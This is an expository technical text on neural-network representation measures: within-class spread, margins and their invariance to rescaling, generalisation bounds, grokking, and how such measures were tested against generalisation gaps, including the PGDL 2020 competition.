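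In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) connect the mean version to linear discriminant analysis, which maximises Fisher's criterion, the squared ratio of the mean logit to its standard deviation. They prove that when a linear classifier trains on Gaussian data with a penalty on large logits, the best weight direction maximises this ratio. In the running example, the best head has v in the direction (1, −4), because the second coordinate varies less and deserves more weight. It would reach 3.35, compared with 2.68 for the example's head.

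### The directional form of CDNV

CDNV counts spread in every direction, but only some of it can move a feature across a boundary. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) therefore introduced a directional CDNV. In the notation of Luthra and colleagues, it is

Ṽ_ij = uᵀΣ_i u / ‖μ_i − μ_j‖²,

where u is the unit vector pointing from one class mean to the other. The numerator is the variance of class i along that line alone. For class A it is 0.625, so Ṽ is 0.625 / 18 = 0.035.

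A nearest-mean classifier chooses between two class means according to which side of their midpoint the feature falls on, measured along the line joining them. Spread at right angles to that line does not affect the choice, so the directional value leaves it out. The directional value never exceeds the one-sided CDNV. If a class spreads equally in all directions of a d-dimensional space, the directional value is 1/d of the one-sided CDNV, so the two can differ by a factor of 512 in a layer with 512 units.

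Luthra and colleagues compared the directional and ordinary CDNV in networks that learned from images without labels. They trained networks with four such methods for 1,000 epochs on mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. The directional CDNV fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.13. The ordinary CDNV fell only modestly and at times rose, so tracking it alone would have missed most of the progress.

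They also show that, if the class means are known exactly, the chance that a nearest-mean classifier mistakes class i for class j is at most 4Ṽ / (1 + 4Ṽ), whatever the shape of the distribution, and that no better bound is possible from the variance alone. For class A, this bound is 12.2%. Applying the same inequality to the logit gap gives a bound of 1 / (1 + r²), where r is the mean gap divided by its standard deviation. With r = 2.68, this is also 12.2%. The two bounds agree because the example's boundary perpendicularly bisects the line segment joining the means. Shivaswamy and Jebara state the equivalent condition: to guarantee an accuracy of at least η, the mean gap must be at least √(η/(1 − η)) standard deviations, or 4.36 for 95%. These guarantees depend on the true mean and variance over all possible inputs, which may differ from those of the training images.

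Directional CDNV changes when units are rescaled separately. Multiplying the first unit by ten raises it to 0.109, three times its original value. This happens because u is computed from the features, which T stretches, and not from the head, which compensates for T. The nearest-mean classifier also changes, so the increase is not simply an error. In the original network, a new feature at (3.4, 1) is nearer to A's mean than to B's. Rescaling moves it to (34, 1), which is nearer to B's mean at (20, 5) than to A's at (50, 2). The head assigns it to A in both networks. Directional CDNV therefore describes a classifier that measures distances between features, while the gap ratio describes the network's own head.

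### Stretching only the harmless directions

Some changes affect only directions that don't separate the class means. For example, stretching the plane tenfold along the diagonal does not change the logit gaps, the line between the class means or the minimum margin. NC1 stays at 0.069, directional CDNV at 0.035 and the gap ratio at 1.34. The ordinary CDNV rises from 0.069 to 3.51, the margin over dispersion falls from 0.95 to 0.13, and the margin over root total variance falls from 0.44 to 0.13.

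Xu and Liu split the within-class variance of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet into the part in the subspace containing the class means and the part perpendicular to it. The first part fell steadily during training while the second kept rising. They also prove that, if there are more features than classes, the within-class covariance can be arbitrarily large without changing the training loss or the class means.

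In 2026, Beck and colleagues froze the penultimate features that a ResNet-18 produces for CIFAR-10 images, multiplied only the component perpendicular to the class means by various factors, and trained a new linear head on the result. As the factor grew, accuracy on new images dropped substantially with the ordinary loss, but much less with a penalty on large logits.

Their theory explains the robust case. The penalised loss depends only on the logits, so if the features are scaled up by a factor of β along the harmless directions, the best head divides its weights on those directions by β, which leaves the logits unchanged. This holds if there are more training examples than features. Without the penalty, gradient descent moves towards the widest Euclidean margin, which depends on the scale of the features along each direction.

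The scale of a harmless direction is irrelevant if the head compensates exactly, but it can matter a great deal if someone trains a new head. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) raises the same objection to comparing representations with measures that are unchanged by any invertible linear transformation. These measures ignore the scale of directions, but neural network training is sensitive to it, as the popularity of batch normalisation suggests.

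### How much invariance is enough

Xu and Liu wanted a measure of spread that needs no trained head and survives every invertible linear change. Their Variability Collapse Index is

VCI = 1 − trace(Σ_T⁺ Σ_B) / rank(Σ_B),

where Σ_T is the covariance of all features around the global mean and the rank counts the directions in which the class means differ. It is 0 when every class has collapsed and 1 when the classes have the same mean. They prove that the trace determines the smallest squared error that any linear head can reach on the features. A linear change doesn't affect that error, because a new head can always undo it, so it doesn't affect the index either. In the running example VCI is 0.082, before and after every edit in this section that keeps the size of the rectangles relative to their distance.

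VCI is also easier to compute reliably than NC1. In Xu and Liu's ResNet-50, the 999th eigenvalue of the between-class covariance was about 0.002, far below the typical nonzero eigenvalue. NC1 divides by this eigenvalue, so a little within-class spread in that direction can dominate NC1's value. VCI inverts the total covariance, whose eigenvalues are much larger.

This invariance is a drawback when images are scarce. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* proves that a measure with this invariance gives the same result for every representation that has at least as many features as there are examples, and for VCI that result is 0. If 500 images have linearly independent features in a 512-unit layer, some linear head fits their labels perfectly, and VCI indicates full collapse even for an untrained network. The gap ratio doesn't have this particular defect because it uses the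 network's existing head.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* ranks hidden units for removal with a score that does not change when individual units are rescaled. The score is a unit's variance times the sum of its squared outgoing weights. If a unit is multiplied by s and its outgoing weights are divided by s, its variance grows by s² and the squared weights shrink by s², so the product stays the same. Adding these products over the units gives class A a spread of 1 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 in the original network and 100 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 after the first unit grows tenfold. The sum leaves out correlations between units, so it changes if a linear map mixes them.

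Researchers disagree about whether a measure has to be invariant to rescaling. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes a measure of how sharply the loss rises around a solution, calls invariance necessary but not sufficient for studying generalisation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, call it desirable but keep measures that lack it. They found that the length of the weight vector can be informative in suitable conditions, such as gradient descent with weight decay, even though rescaling can change it arbitrarily. They also found that measuring a network's complexity from its centred logits was more robust than measuring it from its weights. This supports working with logits, but unlike the gap ratio, their measure grows when the head is scaled up.

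### What happens at full collapse

A ratio that rescaling cannot change can still become useless late in training, for example if both rectangles shrink towards their centres while the head stays the same.

| Ratio | Original | Rectangles 1/10 as large | Rectangles 1/100 as large | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin / root total variance | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Minimum margin / class dispersion | 0.95 | 18.0 | 189 | infinity |
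| Minimum logit gap / its standard deviation | 1.34 | 25.5 | 267 | infinity |
| CDNV and NC1 | 0.069 | 0.00069 | 0.0000069 | 0 |

The limit of 1 is a special case. With K balanced classes at full collapse, the class means lie at the same distance m from the global mean, and the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1). Then:

1. The squared distance between two means is 2m²(1 + 1/(K − 1)) = 2m²K/(K − 1).
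2. The boundary lies halfway between the means, so every feature margin is half that distance, or m√(K/(2(K − 1))).
3. There is no spread within the classes, so the total variance is m² and its root is m.

The ratio for K classes is therefore √(K/(2(K − 1))), which is 1 for two classes, 0.745 for ten and about 0.71 for a thousand. Every fully collapsed network on a ten-class dataset has a ratio of 0.745 at the penultimate layer, however accurately it classifies new images. The limit also depends on the number of classes, so the ratio isn't comparable between datasets that differ in that number.

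The margin over dispersion and the gap ratio keep distinguishing networks, but they grow without limit, and a tiny difference in the remaining spread can change them hugely. Taking logarithms makes the numbers easier to handle, but it doesn't help if the remaining spread is mostly rounding error. In that case, it makes more sense to compute the ratio on images the network has not trained on.

### Which ratio to use

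| Situation | Ratio | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with the same architecture and training recipe, well short of collapse | Feature margin / root total variance | Per-unit factors change it, and it approaches a constant at collapse |
| Hidden layers before the penultimate one | Approximate margin / root total variance at that layer | The logit-gap ratio has no separate value for each layer |
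| Classes within one network | Feature margin / class dispersion | Spread in harmless directions lowers it |
| Networks that differ in width, normalisation or unit scale | Mean or minimum logit gap / its standard deviation within the class | With many classes, compute it for each rival separately |
| Frozen features, with a nearest-mean classifier for new classes | Directional CDNV, together with ordinary CDNV if there are few labelled examples | Per-unit factors change both, and also change the classifier |
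| Frozen features, with a new linear head | VCI | It needs many more images than features |
| Progress towards collapse during training | CDNV or NC1, on a logarithmic scale | Definitions of CDNV differ by a factor of two, and small eigenvalues can inflate NC1 |

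## Why a wide margin and a tight class should mean fewer errors

A ratio that stays the same under every rescaling is not necessarily related to accuracy. The simplest reason to expect a connection is an inequality from probability theory that uses a mean and a variance to bound the error rate.

### One rival class

Take a true class and one rival, and let X be the difference between their logits for a new example of the true class. The network prefers the rival when X is below zero. If X has a positive mean m and a variance v over all new examples of the class, Cantelli's inequality gives

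P(X ≤ 0) ≤ v / (v + m²).

The proof takes three steps. Pick any number u ≥ 0.

1. An example with X ≤ 0 lies at least m below the mean, so for that example (m − X + u)² is at least (m + u)².
2. The average of (m − X + u)² over all examples is v + u². The share of examples for which it reaches (m + u)² therefore can't exceed (v + u²)/(m + u)².
3. This fraction is smallest at u = v/m, where it equals v/(v + m²).

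Class A's logit gaps have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1.25, so this bound is the 12.2% from the previous section. It applies to new examples if their logit gaps have the same mean and variance.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, use the same inequality to bound the error by the spread of the features. The variance of X is the variance of the features along the direction w_y − w_j, times the squared length of that vector. The variance along one direction can't exceed the total within-class variance, so

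P(X ≤ 0) ≤ 1 / (1 + (M/D)²),

where M is the distance from the class mean to the boundary and D is the class dispersion. With two classes, M is also the mean feature margin. A ratio of 3 therefore guarantees at most 10% errors, and a ratio of 10 at most 1%. Class A's ratio is 2.12 / 1.12 = 1.90, which gives 21.7%. That is worse than 12.2% because half of class A's variance runs parallel to the boundary, where it does no harm.

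Even the 12.2% bound is probably far too pessimistic. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with the given mean and variance, including one that puts 12.2% of the examples exactly on the boundary and gives all the others a gap of 3.42. Real logit gaps rarely look like that. If class A's gaps followed a bell curve, about 0.4% of new examples would land on the wrong side.

### Many rivals

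With more than two classes, the network is wrong if any other class scores higher than the true class. The chance that at least one does is at most the sum of the chances for each, so Sakamoto and Sato add the bounds for all the other classes and then average over the true classes.

The third class C from the section on distances has weight vector (1, −3) and bias 1.5. Class A's logit minus C's is 3 or 6, depending on the feature's height, with mean 4.5 and variance 2.25. The bound against C is 2.25 / 22.5 = 10%, and adding the bound against B gives a total of 22.2% for class A. If an example's logits for B and C both exceed its logit for A, this sum counts it twice, although it is only one error.

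With many classes, the sum becomes too large to be useful. If a class in ImageNet had the 12.2% bound against each of its 999 rivals, the total would be about 122, but a probability can't exceed 1. To bring the total down to 10%, the mean gap against every rival would have to be about 100 standard deviations, whereas 3.7 would be enough if the gaps were normally distributed. The argument explains why a wide margin and a small spread should help, but it can't give a realistic error rate for a classifier with many classes.

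### Moving one sample onto another

Cantelli's inequality needs the true mean and variance. Chuang and colleagues proved a bound that starts from the training examples instead. It treats the feature extractor as fixed and uses the Wasserstein-1 k-variance, the average cost per feature of moving one random group of k features onto another. Choose a threshold γ > 0 for the logit gap in advance. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every head satisfies

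error on new data ≤ (share of training examples with gap ≤ γ) + average over classes of (L_c / γ) · V_c + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

V_c is the k-variance of class c, with k equal to the number of training examples in the class. L_c is the Lipschitz constant of the logit gap, which is the most the gap can change per unit of distance the feature moves. At the penultimate layer, L_c is the largest ‖w_c − w_j‖.

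The proof goes as follows:

1. Replace the count of errors with a penalty that is 1 when the gap is zero or negative, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 when the gap is γ. The average penalty on new data is at least the error rate. The average penalty on the training data is at most the share of examples with a gap of γ or less.
2. What remains is the difference between the two averages. One can bound it by asking how much the average penalty could differ between two independent samples of the same class, for the least favourable head.
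3. Move one sample onto the other. A feature that travels a distance r changes its gap by at most L_c · r and its penalty by at most L_c · r / γ. The two averages therefore differ by at most L_c / γ times the average distance travelled.
4. Choose the cheapest way of moving the sample, and average over random samples. The average distance becomes the k-variance.

Chuang and colleagues take the third step from Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality. According to this theorem, the smallest average distance needed to move one distribution onto another equals the largest difference that a function with a slope of at most 1 can have between its averages over the two distributions.

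The bound is low if the features of each class have a small k-variance, few training examples have a gap below γ, and the logit gap changes slowly as the feature moves. Large gaps and a slowly changing head also force the classes apart. Chuang and colleagues prove that if each logit changes by at most L per unit of distance and every example has a gap of at least γ, then features must move an average distance of at least γ/L to carry one class onto another. In the running example that minimum is 1.5, and the actual average is 4.24.

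The bound is a weak guarantee. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the last term is only 0.005, so the bound depends mostly on the k-variance term. If a class spreads over so many dimensions that its k-variance is still about as large as its dispersion, then γ/L_c, a distance in feature space, would have to be ten times the dispersion to bring that term down to 10%. With Cantelli's inequality, three times the dispersion is enough.

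Chuang and colleagues therefore use the bound to compare networks. They set γ to a constant times the average of L_c · V_c, which makes the k-variance term the same for every network. The bound then varies only with the share of training examples whose normalised margin (the logit gap divided by that average) falls below the constant.

### Rescaling the k-variance bound

A compensated rescaling by a factor of a leaves every logit gap unchanged. The features move a times as far apart, so V_c is multiplied by a. The gap changes 1/a times as fast per unit of distance, so L_c is divided by a. The product V_c L_c therefore stays the same, and so does the bound.

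Rescaling a single unit does change it. For class A, splitting the four features into two pairs in all three ways gives these values:

| Class A | Original | Whole layer × 10 | First unit × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of the logit gap | 1.41 | 0.141 | 1.005 |
| k-variance (k = 2) | 1.33 | 13.3 | 7.33 |
| Product | 1.89 | 1.89 | 7.37 |
| Smallest logit gap / product | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

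All three columns describe the same classifier, but the k-variance term is almost four times as large in the last one. The theorem holds in all three cases, though it is much weaker in the third.

Chuang and colleagues also prove a version for the gradient-normalised margin, which is the logit gap divided by the length of its gradient. At the penultimate layer, this margin is the distance to the boundary with the runner-up class, so the threshold γ is also a distance. When the features are scaled up by a factor of a, the margins and the k-variance both grow by that factor, while the Lipschitz constant doesn't change. If γ is fixed, fewer examples fall below it and the k-variance term grows by a factor of a. If γ is scaled by a as well, every term keeps its original value. The ratio they compute, the margin divided by the k-variance, doesn't change with a.

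They set the Lipschitz constant of this margin to 1 because moving a feature by one unit changes its distance from a flat boundary by at most one unit. This can fail when the runner-up changes. With class C included, the feature (2.5, 1) has a gap of 1.5 to both rivals, but it is 1.06 from the boundary with B and 0.5 from the boundary with C. The margin therefore jumps there and has no finite Lipschitz constant. The distance to the nearest boundary has no such jumps, which is another reason to check every rival at the last layer.

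### A bound from the weights

The k-variance bound assumes a fixed feature extractor, though in practice training fits the extractor to the same images. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, avoid this assumption. Their bound covers all networks of a given shape, without biases, and all thresholds γ at once:

error on new data ≤ (share of training examples with gap ≤ γ) + a term of order ‖X‖ R ln(W) / (γn) + a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n).

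Here n is the number of training examples, W is the largest layer width, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs. R is the spectral complexity, the product of two factors. One multiplies together the spectral norms of all the layers, where a layer's spectral norm is the most by which its weight matrix can stretch any vector. For a ReLU network this product limits how fast the output can change with the input. The other factor is

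(Σ (‖A_i − M_i‖₂,₁ / ‖A_i‖_σ)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where A_i is the weight matrix of layer i, ‖A_i‖_σ is its spectral norm, and ‖·‖₂,₁ adds up the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. M_i is a reference matrix that one chooses beforehand, usually zero.

When the reference matrices are zero, rescaling the layers doesn't change the bound, as long as γ scales with the gaps. Multiplying one layer by a and dividing another by a leaves the product of spectral norms unchanged. Each ratio in the sum also stays the same because its numerator and denominator scale by the same factor. Multiplying the head by a multiplies both R and the gaps by a, so the bound stays the same if γ is also multiplied by a.

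For residual networks, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity as the reference matrix, but the bound then changes when layers are rescaled. A 512-unit layer whose weight matrix is the identity contributes nothing to the sum. If its weights grow tenfold, its ratio becomes 9 × 512 / 10, or about 461. Rescaling units separately also changes the bound, even with zero reference matrices, because it changes the two norms by different amounts.

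Bartlett and colleagues tested the normalisation on AlexNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw logit gaps had similar distributions for both kinds of label. After division by R‖X‖/n, the gaps were clearly smaller for the network trained on random labels. By the same measure, MNIST looked far easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. The weights kept growing during training, but the normalised distributions stabilised.

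Chuang and colleagues ran a similar test with two networks that had perfect training accuracy but test errors of 12.9% and 89.7%. Their k-variance margins separated the two networks, while the raw and the gradient-normalised margins hardly did.

### Training features and new features

The spread in all these formulas is the spread over new data, but researchers usually measure it on training images. In a fully collapsed network the training variance is zero, so putting training statistics into Cantelli's inequality gives a predicted error rate of zero. A network that has memorised random labels can also collapse, yet its accuracy on new images is no better than chance.

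*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* separates collapse on the training set from two kinds of collapse on new data. In strong test collapse, every new example lands on the mean of its correct class. This can't happen in practice because the definition covers training sets of every size, so even a network trained on ten images would have to classify all new images as accurately as possible. In weak test collapse, every new example lands on one of the class points, though perhaps the wrong one. This is possible in principle, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy.

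*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* reports experiments with several architectures on five image datasets, with every network trained until it made no training errors. The test features did not collapse in any experiment and stayed far more spread out than the training features.

In a further experiment, researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. With more images, the relative spread of the test features fell and that of the training features rose, so the network with the lowest training spread performed worst. The researchers stopped each run at the same small training loss, and they expect the training spread to vanish at every dataset size if training continues indefinitely. They also warn against reading much into the link between test spread and accuracy, since a network that makes fewer test errors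 will almost necessarily have less scattered test features.

Collapse isn't necessary for accuracy either. Networks that see each training image at most once don't collapse, yet they can match the accuracy of networks trained to fit every image. Collapse can also hurt accuracy when the features are reused for another task. If a network learns only to tell animals from objects in CIFAR-10 and collapses completely on new images, each group of five original classes becomes a single point. No classifier built on those features can exceed 20% accuracy on the ten classes. In experiments where collapse was partial, networks with tighter training classes did worse after fine-tuning on the finer task.

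Later theory shows that whether collapse comes with good accuracy on new data depends on the data. In *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, Hong and Ling (2024) study ReLU networks with two or three layers, trained on data drawn from Gaussian clouds, one for each class. They prove that if the clouds are too close together relative to their width (a low signal-to-noise ratio), a network can collapse and still have poor accuracy on new data. A three-layer network collapses whenever its first layer is wide enough, so we can infer little about the data from its collapse. Their training loss penalises large features, whereas the usual practice is to penalise large weights.

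Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, study data in which a flat boundary with some room on both sides divides each class from the rest. They prove that a three-layer network trained in two stages on such data nearly reaches neural collapse on the training set, and that its test error falls roughly as 1/√n. The theorem does not show that either result causes the other, and the separation of the data may well be responsible for both.

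Sakamoto and Sato bound the difference between the training variance and the true variance, after dividing the features by the length of the longest one. The bound shrinks as 1/√n_c, where n_c is the number of training examples in the class, but grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms divided by the size of the features. It therefore ensures that the two variances are close only if that product is small relative to the features or the class is large.

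### Why accuracy can rise after the last training error

Papyan and colleagues observed that test accuracy kept improving after training accuracy had reached 100%. Growing margins might explain this, whereas the number of training errors can't, since it had already reached zero. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves that as the loss goes to zero, the smallest logit gap in the training set grows without limit. It also gives a bound on test error that includes one divided by the margin for every pair of classes, so the bound tightens as the margins grow.

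However, these margins are raw logit gaps, which grow when the head's weights are scaled up, even if no predicted label changes. The bound also depends on the complexity of the whole family of networks, which must increase if the weights are allowed to grow. In *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the same group showed how the margin depends on scale at full collapse. If every weight vector and every feature has length ρ, the margin between classes i and j is ρ² − w_i · w_j. For ten symmetrically placed classes this is 1.11ρ², so after collapse the margin can grow only if ρ does.

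Experiments also suggest that the margin does not fully explain test accuracy. Networks that had all collapsed to the same symmetrical arrangement, but with the classes at different corners or the whole arrangement rotated, differed considerably in test accuracy, even though all had perfect training accuracy and almost the lowest possible loss.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, avoid the scale problem by measuring the logit gap relative to the size of the weights. They study grokking, in which test accuracy stays low long after the network has fitted the training data and then jumps. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the possible sums in addition modulo 97. It fitted the training sums within a million steps, while its test accuracy was still close to chance. After about ten times as many steps,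 test accuracy jumped to 100%.

The proof covers networks with smooth activations whose output scales by a fixed power of a when all the weights scale by a, so it excludes ReLU networks, which aren't smooth. With large initial weights and a little weight decay, a network covered by the proof first behaves like a linear classifier on features fixed at the start. At about time ln(α)/λ, where α is the scale of the initial weights and λ the weight decay, it moves sharply towards a solution with the largest margin for its weight size.

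The same theory allows for the opposite outcome, which Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking. They built a dataset that the early solution classifies well and the late one badly, and test accuracy dropped suddenly late in training. In both cases training widened the margin relative to the network's weights. This helped only when the data suited the kind of solution that a wide margin favours, such as one that uses only a few of the inputs.

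Sakamoto and Sato attribute the delay to the within-class spread. Under their assumptions, the time training takes to fit the data doesn't depend on the weight decay λ, but the time it takes to shrink the spread is proportional to 1/λ.

One test of this idea used a four-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST. Early in training, the features of training images of two digits lay on the correct sides of the boundary, but the features of new images were scattered widely across it. By step 100,000, the training features had collapsed almost to points, the features of new images were less spread out, and test accuracy had reached 88%. Across five random starts and several strengths of weight decay, the spread of the training features fell as test accuracy rose, well after training accuracy had reached its maximum.

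Han and colleagues (2025) found that neural collapse came before the improvement in accuracy and therefore didn't fully explain it. They used a score that combines the spread within classes with the distance between them. Sakamoto and Sato argue that this score falls early because the distance between classes grows as soon as the network fits the training data, and that the spread within classes alone changes at the same time as test accuracy.

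## Testing whether the measures predict generalisation

The bounds in the previous section suggest that networks with wide margins and tight classes should make fewer errors, but the bounds are too loose to predict how many fewer. To test the measures directly, researchers train many networks with different hyperparameters (settings such as width, depth and weight decay), compute a measure for each network from its training data, and compare the results with the networks' generalisation gaps.

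### Three ways to score a prediction

R-squared suits predictions of the gap itself, in percentage points:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the gaps from their mean).

R² is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when the predictor gives the average generalisation gap for every network. On networks that were not used to fit the predictor, R² can be negative and has no lower limit.

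R² depends on how much the generalisation gap varies across the networks, as well as on the predictor's error. A predictor with a root-mean-square error of 3 points has an R² of 1 − 9/225 = 0.96 if the gaps have a standard deviation of 15 points, but 1 − 9/16 = 0.44 if their standard deviation is 4 points.

Kendall's rank correlation compares only the order of the networks by margin with their order by test accuracy. For every pair, one checks whether the network with the larger margin also has the higher test accuracy. The correlation is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so 0.5 means that the network with the larger margin is the more accurate one in three pairs out of four. Misordering two networks with accuracies of 90.1% and 90.2% lowers the correlation as much as misordering two with 60% and 90%.

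A measure can also have a high overall Kendall correlation when it tracks the effects of only one or two hyperparameters. Mouton found an example among 54 networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Margins measured at the input had a correlation of 0.68 with test accuracy, and margins at the first hidden layer had 0.70. He then computed the correlation separately among networks that differed in a single hyperparameter. The correlation for input margins was 1.00 when only depth varied and 0.93 when only dropout varied, but 0.11 for weight decay and −0.15 for batch size. The correlation for hidden margins was at least 0.59 for all four hyperparameters.

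The conditional mutual information score guards against this problem. It works as follows:

1. Choose two hyperparameters, such as depth and dropout, and group the networks that have the same values of both.
2. For each pair of networks within a group, record which one has the higher measure and which one has the larger gap.
3. Compute how much the first record reveals about the second (their mutual information), as a percentage of the most it could reveal.
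4. Repeat for every choice of two hyperparameters and keep the lowest percentage.

On the SVHN networks, the input margin scored 6 and the hidden margin 37.

These scores look low to anyone used to correlations. If each outcome is equally common, a measure that picks the right network in 60% of pairs scores about 3, rising to about 19 for 75% of pairs and 53 for 90%. The score has no sign, so a measure that picks the wrong network in 90% of pairs also scores 53. A high score doesn't prove that the measure causes good generalisation, because the score can only control for hyperparameters that were recorded and varied.

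### Regression on margin distributions

In 2018, Jiang and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind on feature and input margins. They trained 216 nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with generalisation gaps of 1 to 35 points; 216 residual networks with 32 layers on CIFAR-10, with gaps of 6 to 13.5 points; and 324 more residual networks on CIFAR-100, with gaps of 1 to 75 points.

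For each network, they used the 20 numbers described earlier to summarise the margin distributions at the input and three hidden layers, after dividing the margins by the root total variance. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the gap from the logarithms of these numbers. The table gives the adjusted R², which includes a penalty for the number of regression inputs.

| Inputs to the regression | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
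|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 numbers, normalised | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| All 20 numbers, not normalised | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Normalised, without logarithms | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Best single layer, normalised | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Logit gap divided by spectral complexity | 0.73 | – | – |

The last row uses the normalisation of Bartlett and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues did not apply to residual networks because it must be carefully adapted to the shortcut connections. On networks left out of the fit, the normalised regression reached R² values of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96.

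Normalising the margins helped surprisingly little, given that rescaling can make raw margins arbitrarily large. This is probably because the regression uses logarithms. If a layer's features grow by a factor of a, all five of its logarithms grow by ln a, so the prediction stays the same if the layer's five coefficients add up to zero. The published coefficients come close to this. For the first hidden layer of the CIFAR-100 networks, they include 4.66, −14.3 and 9.95, but the five add up to about 0.2. The regression therefore relies largely on ratios between different points of the margin distribution, which uniform rescaling cannot change.

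R² depends on how varied the networks are, as the residual networks on CIFAR-10 show. Their R² was lower than that of the convolutional networks, even though their typical prediction error was smaller, about 2 points compared with 4.

The last of the three hidden layers predicted the generalisation gap best on CIFAR-10, for both kinds of network, but worst on CIFAR-100, where its adjusted R² was 0.54 compared with 0.95 for the first. A single regression fitted to all the networks together still reached an adjusted R² of 0.93, so the same coefficients work reasonably well for different depths and datasets.

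A network can have a small gap and still be a poor classifier, for example if it gets 62% accuracy on the training images and 60% on new ones. To get a wide range of gaps, Jiang and colleagues trained some networks with so much weight decay that their training accuracy fell. Even if a fitted regression predicts the gap well, that doesn't show that a larger margin by itself means a better network.

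### The 2020 competition

The next test, the NeurIPS 2020 competition Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), removed both of these difficulties. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) invited researchers to submit complexity measures that predict how well networks generalise. Each measure had to rank the networks directly, with no regression to correct it.

PGDL contains 550 trained networks in eight tasks. The networks in a task share a dataset and a general design but differ in depth, width, dropout, weight decay and similar settings. All of them have a training accuracy of about 99% or more, so ranking them by generalisation gap is practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy. Entrants could develop their measures on four tasks, and the organisers ranked the measures by average conditional mutual information score on the other four, which entrants could not see.

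The winners were Natekar and Sharma (2020), with *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. Their best entry uses the Davies-Bouldin index, a ratio of class dispersion to the distance between classes. For classes i and j, the ratio is

(D_i + D_j) / ‖μ_i − μ_j‖,

where D is the class dispersion and μ the class mean. The standard index takes the highest ratio for each class and averages over the classes, but Natekar and Sharma got better results on most tasks by averaging over all the pairs. In the running example the index is (1.12 + 1.12) / 4.24 = 0.53. When two classes have equal dispersion, it is twice the square root of their CDNV, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses. Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change it, but multiplying only the first unit by ten raises it to 0.66.

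The entry multiplies this index by a second measure. For the second measure, Natekar and Sharma averaged pairs of training images from the same class, pixel by pixel, and counted how often the network assigned the blended image to a different class. This measure doesn't use features. The product of the two measures scored an average of 22.9 on the hidden tasks.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from class dispersion, because Natekar and Sharma published separate scores for only two of the development tasks. On SVHN, the index alone scored 8, the blended images 23 and the product 32. On a CIFAR-10 task, the index scored 1.8 and the product 0. These scores use the first hidden layer, which they chose because it makes networks of different shapes easier to compare. The index alone scored 25 on CIFAR-10 and 22 on SVHN at the third layer from the end, but they picked that layer knowing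 how the networks in these tasks were built.

They advise against using the penultimate layer, suggesting that its features may have converged by the end of training whether or not the network generalises well. Neural collapse causes the same difficulty for any spread measured on training features.

Natekar and Sharma also submitted two entries that averaged the normalised hidden margins of altered training images, such as blended or recoloured ones. The theory was that two networks with similar margins on images they have seen may differ on images they haven't. Both entries did better than the cluster entry on the development tasks, averaging 31.6 and 30.1 against its 19.9, but much worse on the hidden tasks, averaging 13.9 and 9.3. The runner-up in the competition, which measured robustness to altered images, fell from 39.0 to 10.2.

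### Dividing the margin by a spread

In 2021, Chuang and colleagues tested the effect of normalisation on the same eight tasks. They compared three versions of the median margin at one layer of each network: the plain distance, the distance divided by the root total variance, and the distance divided by the average k-variance of the classes. The last two do not change when a layer is rescaled uniformly. The deep layer in the table is the eighth convolutional layer, or the deepest one in shallower networks. The scores are conditional mutual information, and the accuracy ranges come from Mouton.

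| Task | Range of test accuracy | Deep layer, plain | Deep layer / root total variance | Deep layer / k-variance | First layer / root total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 67–86% | 0.39 | 38.18 | 40.92 | 19.22 |
| SVHN | 70–95% | 31.81 | 41.52 | 45.61 | 36.90 |
| CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 54–68% | 7.17 | 6.59 | 6.54 | 31.70 |
| CINIC-10, no normalisation | 25–67% | 1.70 | 16.70 | 15.80 | 16.56 |
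| Oxford Flowers | 58–74% | 0.17 | 0.43 | 1.13 | 4.67 |
| Oxford Pets | 45–52% | 0.79 | 5.65 | 5.92 | 4.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG | 90–94% | 2.12 | 2.35 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented images | 84–93% | 1.16 | 10.11 | 8.07 | 25.06 |
| Average | | 5.7 | 15.2 | 15.5 | 17.3 |

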